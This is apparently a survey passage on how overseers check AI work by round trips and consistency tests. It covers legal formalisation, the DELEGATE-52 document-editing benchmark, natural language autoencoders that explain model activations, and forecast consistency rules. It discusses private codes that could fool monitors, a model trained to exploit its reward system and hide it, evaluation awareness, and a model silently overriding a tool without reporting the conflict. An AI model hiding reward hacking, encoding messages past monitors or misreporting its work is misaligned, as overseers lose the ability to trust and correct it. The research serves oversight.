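In Dafny, the blind method is better in every respect. In Lean, it raises far fewer false alarms but passes wrong statements nearly three times as often as the direct comparison, so a pass from it is weaker evidence. One likely reason is that only the Lean set includes changes such as "less than" to "at most", which an English paraphrase can easily lose. An overseer who mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong Lean statements should prefer the direct comparison, despite its lower average.

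The advantage may also disappear as models improve. When the judge saw the formal statement as well as the English translation, the method added as much as 27 points for the weakest judge but nothing for the strongest. Amster and colleagues created the incorrect statements by applying fixed rules, so the false pass rates could differ for mistakes that models make themselves.

### Formalising twice

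A program can compare two formal statements more strictly than a model can compare two English ones. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applies such a comparison to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver then either proves the two logical versions equivalent or finds a case where they differ.

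Suppose a rule bans drivers from overtaking near a bridge unless an officer directs them to. If the first step drops the exception, the English translation will ban overtaking near a bridge without exception. The third step turns this back into the same logic, and the solver confirms that the two versions match. The solver doesn't compare either version with the original rule, so the match shows only that the second and third steps are consistent. Amrollahi and colleagues recognise that the two versions can agree and both be wrong, and call agreement "necessary but not sufficient".

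Amrollahi and colleagues do find that agreement is informative. They used a separate model to compare each original rule with its English back-translation, and rules that failed the solver's test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as those that passed. But a bad back-translation could cause both the failed test and the change in meaning, even when the first formalisation was right. So the result doesn't show how often the test catches a wrong formalisation, which is what an overseer needs to know.

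When a rule fails, another model examines the steps to find the first mistake, and the system redoes that step and those after it, up to three times. This worked best when Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed the mistake. GPT-5.2 was unreliable at diagnosis, and replacing it with Claude for that task alone made the targeted repairs more successful than the alternatives.

A better test would formalise the original rule twice in separate sessions and have the solver compare the results. A dropped exception would show up unless both sessions dropped it. Clover's comment-to-annotations check works this way, which helps explain why it caught so many errors. This kind of test fails when both sessions misread the text in the same way. If a permit is valid "until 1 June", both might include 1 June although the law excludes it (see "Shared errors, and how to measure what a check is worth").

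The overseer could also compare the texts clause by clause, as *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) does, checking that every clause of the original has a counterpart in the formal version and vice versa. If the formal version drops an "unless" clause, that clause in the original has no counterpart.

### DELEGATE-52: ten round trips through a document

Office work often involves documents that are too long to reread after every change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests how well models preserve such documents. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and sheet music. Each set comes with five to ten pairs of instructions, one to make a change and one to undo it.

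In one set, the document is the ledger of a non-profit organisation. The forward instruction is to split it into files by type of expense, and the backward instruction is to merge the files into one ledger in date order. A model carries out each instruction in a new session, with some related but irrelevant documents also supplied. It then receives the next pair of instructions and starts from the ledger it produced last time. After ten round trips, or 20 interactions, a perfect model would return the original ledger.

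To score the result, Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program for each field. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot. General-purpose comparisons did much worse. When GPT 5.4 rated pairs of documents of similar length, its ratings correlated with the programs' scores at only 0.47, and model judges tended to give ratings that were too high.

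They tested 19 models. The table shows the average scores of six, and the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
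| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The top three models, all frontier models at the time, lost about 25% on average. Models did best on Python code, where 17 of the 19 finished with almost no loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% or better in only 11 of the 52 fields.

A few large losses account for about 80% of the total damage, even though the averages make the decline look steady. Most Gemini runs never had a large loss. Spot checks are therefore risky, because a document may stay intact through several edits and then lose a fifth of its content in the next. Results after one round trip also don't reliably predict results after ten. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly level after the first, but ended almost 16 points apart.

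Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant documents raised its main score from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving it tools to run code and edit files lowered the main score to 68.3, though Laban and colleagues used a basic setup and say that a better one might help. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas frontier models mostly altered it, which is harder to notice.

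Newer models may well do much better. GPT 5.4 came out 16 months after the tested version of GPT 4o and scored almost five times as high.

### Did the models really do the edits?

To see whether models were copying documents instead of editing them, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 examine 12,409 steps and judge whether the tested model had tried to follow the instruction, even if it failed. In 93.8% of the steps, the model had attempted all or part of the task. Even among round trips that scored below 20, the figure was 82.3%, so most low scores came from failed attempts.

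However, the model attempted only part of the task in 16.7% of all steps, and in 9.5% of the steps in nearly perfect round trips. A partial edit is probably easier to undo, so some scores are likely too high.

A complete attempt can also be wrong and still score well. Suppose a model splitting the ledger puts a train ticket in the food file. When it merges the files by date, the ticket returns to its original place and the ledger matches the original exactly. But a manager who wanted only the split files would have the wrong totals for both food and travel. Laban and colleagues accept that their score measures how well content survives, not whether each edit was good.

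As with translation, a low score doesn't show whether the forward or the backward step caused the damage. Half of the 20 interactions are instructions to undo an edit, which real users rarely need, so the 25% loss doesn't show how much damage ten ordinary edits would do.

Laban and colleagues assume that the backward step rarely corrects an error from the forward step, because models vary too much from one run to the next for their mistakes to cancel. That seems optimistic, since the model trained on farm-machinery manuals regularly restored obligations that the translation had weakened, and a model that misreads an instruction may misread its opposite in the same way. Laban and colleagues also report that low scores matched real damage when they inspected documents by hand, but this doesn't show how many errors went undetected in documents with high scores.

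For some edits, an overseer can replace the unreliable backward step with a short script. After a model splits the ledger, the script can merge the files, sort the entries by date and compare them with the original. Apart from the order of entries on the same day, any difference must come from the split. The misfiled train ticket would still pass, so the script also needs to check that every entry in the travel file has the account code for travel.

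## Reconstructing a model's internal state from a description of it

In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a round-trip method in which one model describes another's internal state in English and a third tries to rebuild that state from the description. Researchers can measure how closely the rebuilt state matches the original, but they have no independent record of what the state means. They therefore can't check the description as directly as they can check a ledger that a model has split into files, where someone can open the travel file and notice that a train ticket is missing.

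### What an activation is

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers that update them. An activation is the list for one token after one layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each activation contains 3,584 numbers. An activation can encode information the model has computed by that point, such as the topic of a text or the first digit of a sum, but a person can't read that information by looking at the numbers.

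Researchers can use a linear probe to check an activation for one particular property, such as whether the text is French or Spanish. The probe is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, fitted to labelled examples. But researchers have to choose the property in advance and find those examples. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents its method as a way to turn an activation into readable text without deciding beforehand what to look for.

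### Into words and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a few short passages about it, which they call an explanation. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces a list of numbers. Training the pair means reducing this loss:

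L = average of ‖h − r(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the explanation and r(z) is the reconstructor's output. The double bars and the square mean that the two lists are subtracted number by number, and the squared differences added up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If returning the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

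Untrained copies produce nonsense because the verbalizer has never seen an activation in place of a word, so the first stage of training used summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. It read snippets of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet stopped. The verbalizer learned to turn activations into these summaries, and the reconstructor learned to turn the summaries back into activations. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4.

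The second stage needs no summaries. The verbalizer writes explanations and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor adjusts to reduce its error. Nothing in this stage compares the explanations with the facts. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the first stage. The score rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### What the explanations get right

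Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained these autoencoders for three Claude models and tested the explanations in five settings where they could predict something the activation should contain. Results on all five improved as the reconstruction score rose, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6. The improvement shows that the explanations became more informative, but it doesn't show that they revealed anything beyond the original text, because a model that read that text would probably do well on all five tests.

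The better evidence comes from cases that the researchers confirmed by other methods. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed a mention of vodka in the message to champagne, so the vodka was not the cause. The explanations led them to suspect training examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

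In another case, the model was completing a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the explanation, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

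In a third case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on its own answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this.

These cases show that explanations can be right about a model's processing, but not how often they are, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues selected the cases for their paper.

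### False claims and better reconstruction

Explanations also contain confabulations, which are specific, plausible claims that are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation included the name of a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the checkable claims from explanations and compare them with the source texts. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The overall rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction score rose.

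The researchers tested whether the reconstructor could expose false claims, which should not help it rebuild the activation. They deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error increased. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but results for individual explanations were too noisy for an overseer to tell from the increase whether a particular claim was true.

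False claims related to the text also mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that one would expect this if the reconstructor rewarded closeness instead of truth. For example, naming the wrong Korean chronicle still helps because it points to Korean history.

Results from smaller models are more worrying. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They used a separate model to split each explanation into claims and check whether the source text supported them. They also counted writing defects, such as repetition and contradictions. They combined the two measures into an index, which rose with the reconstruction score,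 with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models.

Some of that rise comes from worse writing, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw in the Claude models too. But the share of unsupported claims also rose, to between 78% and 84%. The share was between 76% and 93% for four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. In one case, the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave three different real names, all wrong.

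The same explanations became more useful during training. Lek and colleagues asked a judge questions about a text, giving it either the right explanation or one for a very similar text with a different answer. The advantage of having the right explanation roughly doubled during training. So explanations can gain both information and false details, while an overseer who watched only the reconstruction score would see steady improvement.

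An experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner shows even more clearly that an autoencoder can reconstruct well without writing plausible explanations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that they used the first training stage to teach one autoencoder to write implausible explanations. After the second stage, its reconstruction score was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal autoencoder. A judge found 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

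### Testing for private codes

A verbalizer and a reconstructor trained together might develop a code that no human reader would notice, as image-translation networks have (see "What models learn when consistency is the training goal"). In early runs without the summary stage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes got garbled text while the reconstruction score rose.

The researchers looked for less obvious codes by rewriting finished explanations and checking whether the score fell. Shuffling the points would destroy information hidden in their order, while paraphrasing the explanation or translating it into French should destroy information hidden in the choice of words. All three changes lowered the score only slightly, and the drops did not grow during training. Cutting an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but that also removes ordinary information.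 They concluded that there was little evidence of hidden codes.

However, these tests would miss a code that uses the meaning of the words. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Japan" whenever a text was about Korea, and the reconstructor had learned to treat "Japan" as Korea. A paraphrase or a French translation would still mention Japan, so the score would probably not drop.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports codes of roughly this kind in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes. A template generated each text, so the true content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on false wording. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. Changing a claim that carried a code damaged the reconstruction in 53% to 89% of cases with the original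 reconstructor, but in 8% to 23% with the new one. Both reconstructors still relied on true claims, so the new one was not simply worse at reading.

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such a code. If the verbalizer swaps its texts in any reversible way and the reconstructor undoes the swap before reading, the rebuilt activation doesn't change, just as a translator's errors cancel when it swaps "hot" and "cold" in both directions. The proof doesn't show that trained autoencoders use such codes, and the first training stage makes extreme ones unlikely. But it does mean that telling whether explanations are in plain English requires evidence other than the reconstruction score.

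### Identifying an activation without describing it

A plain-English explanation can also be wrong even when the activation can be reconstructed well from it. The reconstructor needs enough information to distinguish the activation from others, and a false description may provide that. Similarly, a witness who remembers a red coat can help the police find the right person in a crowd and still be wrong about what that person did.

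Two months before Anthropic's paper, Chalnev (2026) described a similar system for Qwen3-8B in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. Chalnev took 1,000 activations, generated a description of each, rebuilt an activation from the description and looked for the closest match among the originals. The closest match was the correct original 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Chalnev warned that this result mainly shows that the round trip works and is little evidence that the descriptions are good.

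For a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the system described Sarah giving away marbles. The person and the objects are wrong, but few other texts in a pool of 1,000 are likely to involve a woman giving away things that someone has to count. When the model read sums such as "4 * 7 = ", the descriptions mostly contained numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the answer was. A linear probe on the same kind of activation got the first digit right every time on sums of medium difficulty, so the activation held information that the descriptions left out.

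A correct description can still mislead an overseer. If the verbalizer picks up enough context to guess the arithmetic problem, it might solve the problem itself and write down the answer. The overseer would then believe that the original model had already found the answer when it hadn't.

Šekrst and Geld use an invented explanation to distinguish identifying an activation from characterising it. The explanation states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation. The second characterises it by giving its role in what the model does, which is the part an overseer cares about. But if the first part is enough for the reconstructor, deleting the second changes nothing. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class also changes nothing,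 unless the new wording happens to affect the output.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto tested how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims by changing one specific claim in an explanation to a false alternative, leaving the rest alone, and measuring how far the reconstruction score dropped. A score of 0 is the level expected by chance, and 1 is perfect. The unedited explanations, from Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.84.

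Replacing a claim with a false alternative lowered the reconstruction score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims, and by more than 0.02 for 4.2%. For nearly all the others, the two versions scored about equally well. A good reconstruction is therefore about as likely whether such a claim is true or false (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and should hardly change an overseer's confidence in it.

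Dingeto treats 2% as a lower bound because the test often misses claims that matter. In a related control, the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if the true share were several times higher, most specific claims would still be unsupported. The score collapsed when Dingeto masked the explanation's content words, so it did depend on the gist.

### Choosing between a true account and a false one

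The most important question for an overseer is whether reading the explanation helps someone tell a true account from a false one. Denamganaï tested this on 96 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with an AI chatbot. Qwen2.5-7B processed each conversation to produce the activations. It also wrote short accounts of the conversation, such as what the user had asked for, and up to eight false versions of each account, each with one or two facts changed. A judge model read the explanation of one activation from near the end of the conversation and tried to pick the true account.

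The judge ranked the right account above a wrong one about 86% of the time when the wrong accounts came from other conversations, but only 61.5% of the time when they were the altered versions. Some false versions look odd even without evidence, so Denamganaï also tested the judge with explanations from unrelated conversations, a control discussed in "Shared errors, and how to measure what a check is worth". The judge still scored 56.3% with those. The right explanation therefore added about five points, or 12% of the possible improvement, compared with 26% for Gemma-3-12B. When the judge read the conversation itself, it was almost always right.

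The verbalizer may not be the only cause of this result. A linear probe on the activation did little better against the altered versions. Much of the detail may therefore not be recoverable from a single activation by simple methods. A private code between a verbalizer and its own reconstructor doesn't explain the result. Gemma's reconstructor, which had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, could use Qwen's explanations about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor could. Gemma's reconstructor had an advantage with Gemma's explanations in one version of the test, but it still couldn't reliably separate true accounts from false ones.

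In a second experiment, the models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The conversation doesn't reveal which happened, but Denamganaï could find out by running the same question without the hint.

The activation contained some information about whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe ranked a case where it had above one where it hadn't 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. Yet none of the 1,095 explanations mentioned the hint. Denamganaï read them at only one position, just before the answer, so explanations from elsewhere in the text might have done better. The models were also far smaller than Claude. Still, an overseer would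 want an explanation to reveal this kind of fact, and the probe, a much simpler tool, found it.

### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to give a single best guess. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, an explanation that narrows this to east or west is informative. But the average of east and west is the same as the average of all four directions, so the best single guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no reward.

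Flow-NLA is an alternative to ordinary training that gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the explanation. The verbalizer earns a reward when its explanation helps remove the blur. For example, if the blurred copy points roughly north-east and the explanation narrows the direction to east or west, the reconstructor can infer that it is east. The table compares Flow-NLA with ordinary training.

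| Model | Unsupported claims, ordinary | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, ordinary | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The explanations remain about as useful for classification and contain fewer unsupported claims, though most claims are still unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't require the source text to support the claims either.

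Dingeto's method, RECAP, instead changes the model under study. It trains the model alongside small linear probes that predict chosen facts from its activations, such as whether a certain word appeared recently. This encourages the model to store those facts in a form that a probe can read. After training, an overseer can fit a new probe and use it to check the claims in an explanation.

Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M, a very small language model. The new probe ranked true claims above false ones 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% without RECAP. In a harder test, an adversary replaced a true word in the explanation with the false word that kept the reconstruction score highest. The probe still got 95.2% right, while without RECAP it was no better than chance. When Dingeto chose 64 words to track, any loss in the model's ability to predict text was too small to distinguish from zero.

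RECAP improved the probe only for the chosen facts, not for other words. An overseer also needs the right answers during training, which are easy to get for words in a text but much harder to get for a hidden intention. RECAP has to be part of the model's training, so it cannot help an overseer who is not allowed to retrain the model.

### Explanations as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good reconstruction as proof. They recommend reading explanations for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. In their tests, true claims recurred more often than false ones. For readers who follow this advice, the main harm from a wrong explanation is the time spent investigating it.

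The Russian replies show what this can achieve, because nobody would have known to ask whether the model had mistaken an English speaker for a Russian one. Anthropic also reports a test in which an AI auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Without access to the training data, the auditor discovered the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the explanations, but in less than 3% when it had other tools. When the auditor could search the early training documents that described the flaws, the explanations did not help.

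Šekrst and Geld object that confirmation is hardest in the cases that matter most. If a model has a hidden goal that nobody planted, there may be no training document or other record of the truth. They propose that explanations list identifying and characterising claims separately, with an error rate for the claims that people can check. They also suggest testing the characterising claims by the method used on the couplet. An overseer would edit a claim, reconstruct the activation from the original and edited explanations, and compare the results. If the reconstructions are the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If they differ, the overseer can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes in the way the claim implies.

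The dispute is clearest over whether a model recognises that it is being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, explanations of Claude's internal state indicated that it recognised the test on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this measure by rewriting test prompts to look more realistic and by pushing activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested. The measure generally moved in the expected direction. However, on a test involving blackmail, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly mentioned its suspicion. They therefore advise using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

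Šekrst and Geld argue these checks show that a pattern inside the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that the pattern is a belief about being tested. It might only respond to artificial wording or the usual benchmark format. A belief should affect behaviour in a particular way, for example by making the model more careful when it mistakes a harmless task for a test. An overseer could look for that effect by strengthening the pattern during ordinary work, when the model has no other reason to be more careful.

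## Comparing answers to logically related questions

An overseer can compare a model's answers with one another using many rules like the one about Argentina's World Cup chances. In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tried such rules in chess, forecasting and law. The language models they tested are long out of date, but the experiments still show how the rules work.

### Chess, forecasts and court cases

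Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays far better than any human, scores a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (they will win). The score shouldn't change if White and Black swap set-ups, or if someone rotates a board that has no pawns. For a given player, it should also stay nearly the same after the only legal move, or after the move Leela recommends, because the score is already based on best play.

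| Change to the position | Positions tested | Score moved by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, the chess engine Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could now force mate. Random testing rarely finds such blunders. A search that repeatedly altered positions to increase the disagreement between the two estimates found up to nine times as many large disagreements as random testing did.

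The forecast probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. Some quantities can move in only one direction over time, so a forecast of the men's 100-metre record shouldn't get slower from 2028 to 2032. GPT-4 seriously broke the negation rule on 10.9% of questions, the rewording rule on 12.5% and the rule about time on 16.0%. It did worst on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, seriously violating it in 58.8% of cases. GPT-3.5 did worse on all four.

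A legal judgement shouldn't depend on the wording of the facts. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts human-rights violations, and rewording the fact that most influenced the prediction reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. They also asked GPT-3.5 to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, and in 78 cases (5%) it refused bail but granted it when the suspect had a worse criminal record. The other decisions may still have been bad, because each case had only a few features and the model could consistently apply a simple rule that was bad law.

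### Generating the questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated the method for forecasts:

1. They collect yes-or-no questions from forecasting websites, or have a model write them from news articles.
2. A model combines the questions into new ones, such as whether two events will both happen. It first rates how relevant the events are to each other, so that nobody has to forecast SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest.
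3. Another model call rejects combinations that don't have the intended logical relation.
4. The forecaster answers each question separately, and a program measures how badly the answers break the rule.

The third step matters because a violation proves an error only if the rule applies. For example, the answer to both "Will parliament pass the bill by June?" and "Will parliament reject the bill by June?" could be no, because parliament could postpone the vote, so answers of 40% to each would be reasonable.

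### Pricing an inconsistency

Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning an election and gives the Republicans 60% as well. If the forecaster means this, they should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the Democrats win, and the same for a Republican ticket. Someone who sells them both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the seller makes at least 20 cents whoever wins. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a Dutch book exists exactly when no probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities.

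At fixed prices the seller could repeat this trade forever, so the profit would have no limit. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which prices move as people trade. A trader who moves a price from q to p earns log(p/q) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. In the election, the trader does best by moving both prices to 50%. They lose on the winning party, since log(0.5/0.6) is −0.182, and gain on the losing party, since log(0.5/0.4) is 0.223. The guaranteed profit is 0.041. For an event with forecast a and its negation with forecast b, the general formula is

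profit = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. Answers of 50% and 60%, which add up to 110% instead of 100%, allow about that much profit. The formula is stricter near certainty. Answers of 89% and 1% are also ten points off, but they allow a profit of about 0.057.

These logarithms are also a standard way to score forecasts, so the profit of 0.041 means that answering 50% to both questions would have raised the forecaster's total score by 0.041 whichever party won. This shows that the pair of forecasts was worse than an alternative available at the time, even though one outcome can't prove a forecast of 60% wrong.

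By this measure, o1-mini, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, broke the negation rule on 58% of the questions from forecasting websites and the rewording rule on 56%.

### A forecaster who knows nothing

The best correction in the election example, 50% for each party, is also what someone who knew nothing about politics might answer. Someone who answers 50% to every question would pass seven of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues use:

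| Rule | What the probabilities must satisfy | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Passes |
| Rewording | P(A) = P(A in other words) | Passes |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | Passes |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Passes |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | Passes |
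| And with or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Passes |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | Passes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | Fails, 50% against 100% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Fails, 25% against 50% |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | Fails, 12.5% against 50% |

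A race with three candidates would also expose this forecaster, because their answers would add up to 150%.

A slightly more careful forecaster who knows just as little could pass all ten rules by treating unrelated events A and B as separate coin tosses, giving 50% to each event, 25% to both, 75% to at least one and 50% to B given A. Confident but baseless forecasts can also pass. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

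Adding more rules can't solve this. By de Finetti's theorem, a forecaster's answers that satisfy every possible rule are guaranteed only to fit some probability distribution, which could still be a poor one. As with the linearity test, the overseer also needs anchors, which here are questions whose outcomes are already known.

### Do consistent models forecast better?

Real models may not resemble these invented forecasters. Paleka and colleagues compared each model's violations with its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

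On questions from forecasting websites, violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores, so less consistent models were also less accurate. On questions from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. Violations of the negation rule were a much less reliable guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 on the forecasting-website questions and −0.36 on the news questions. For all ten rules together, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. But the models' error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, also correlated with the same Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the link may therefore be due to stronger models being better at both consistency and forecasting, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge.

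Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked it 14 questions about the next day, each in a separate session. In one example, a model estimated a 40% chance that the return would fall in one range and a 38.33% chance that it would fall in the next, which add up to 78.33%. But it estimated an 81.67% chance for the two ranges combined.

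Inconsistency is measured as the guaranteed profit when the bets are capped at one ticket in total. In the election example, the arbitrageur could sell half a ticket on each party and keep at least 10 cents. The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The newer Claude and GPT models were all less consistent than GPT-OSS-120B on this task.

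The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.91. However, the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and the difference was statistically clear for just 32 of the 105 pairs of models. Some models may also have seen the outcomes in training. As with translation, even a solid correlation would mainly help an overseer choose a model rather than judge a single answer.

### Making forecasts consistent

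Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing inconsistency makes forecasts more accurate. Their system asks GPT-4o mini related questions and replaces its forecast with the price that the trader in their imaginary market would set. Four rounds with the negation rule cut negation violations from 43% to 9%, but violations of the conditional rule rose from 88% to 96%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Corrections based on rewording improved the Brier score to 0.175. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method brought no reliable gain in accuracy, and warned that a model trained for consistency might learn to pass the checks without forecasting better (see "What models learn when consistency is the training goal").

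This seems to conflict with the guarantee that a correction improves the total score. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, proves a similar guarantee for Brier scores. Let r be the list of stated forecasts, c the nearest consistent list and p the true probabilities. If the true probabilities obey the rules, then

‖c − p‖² ≤ ‖r − p‖² − ‖r − c‖².

The total squared error therefore falls by at least the squared distance that the forecasts moved, but a single forecast can get worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts a 40% chance on a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance on the same candidate winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025, but the first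 forecast goes from exactly right to five percentage points off.

Something similar may have happened to GPT-4o mini. If a model is worse at negated questions than at the originals, combining its answers to both will tend to make its answers to the originals worse. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on original questions and 0.176 on their negations (lower is better).

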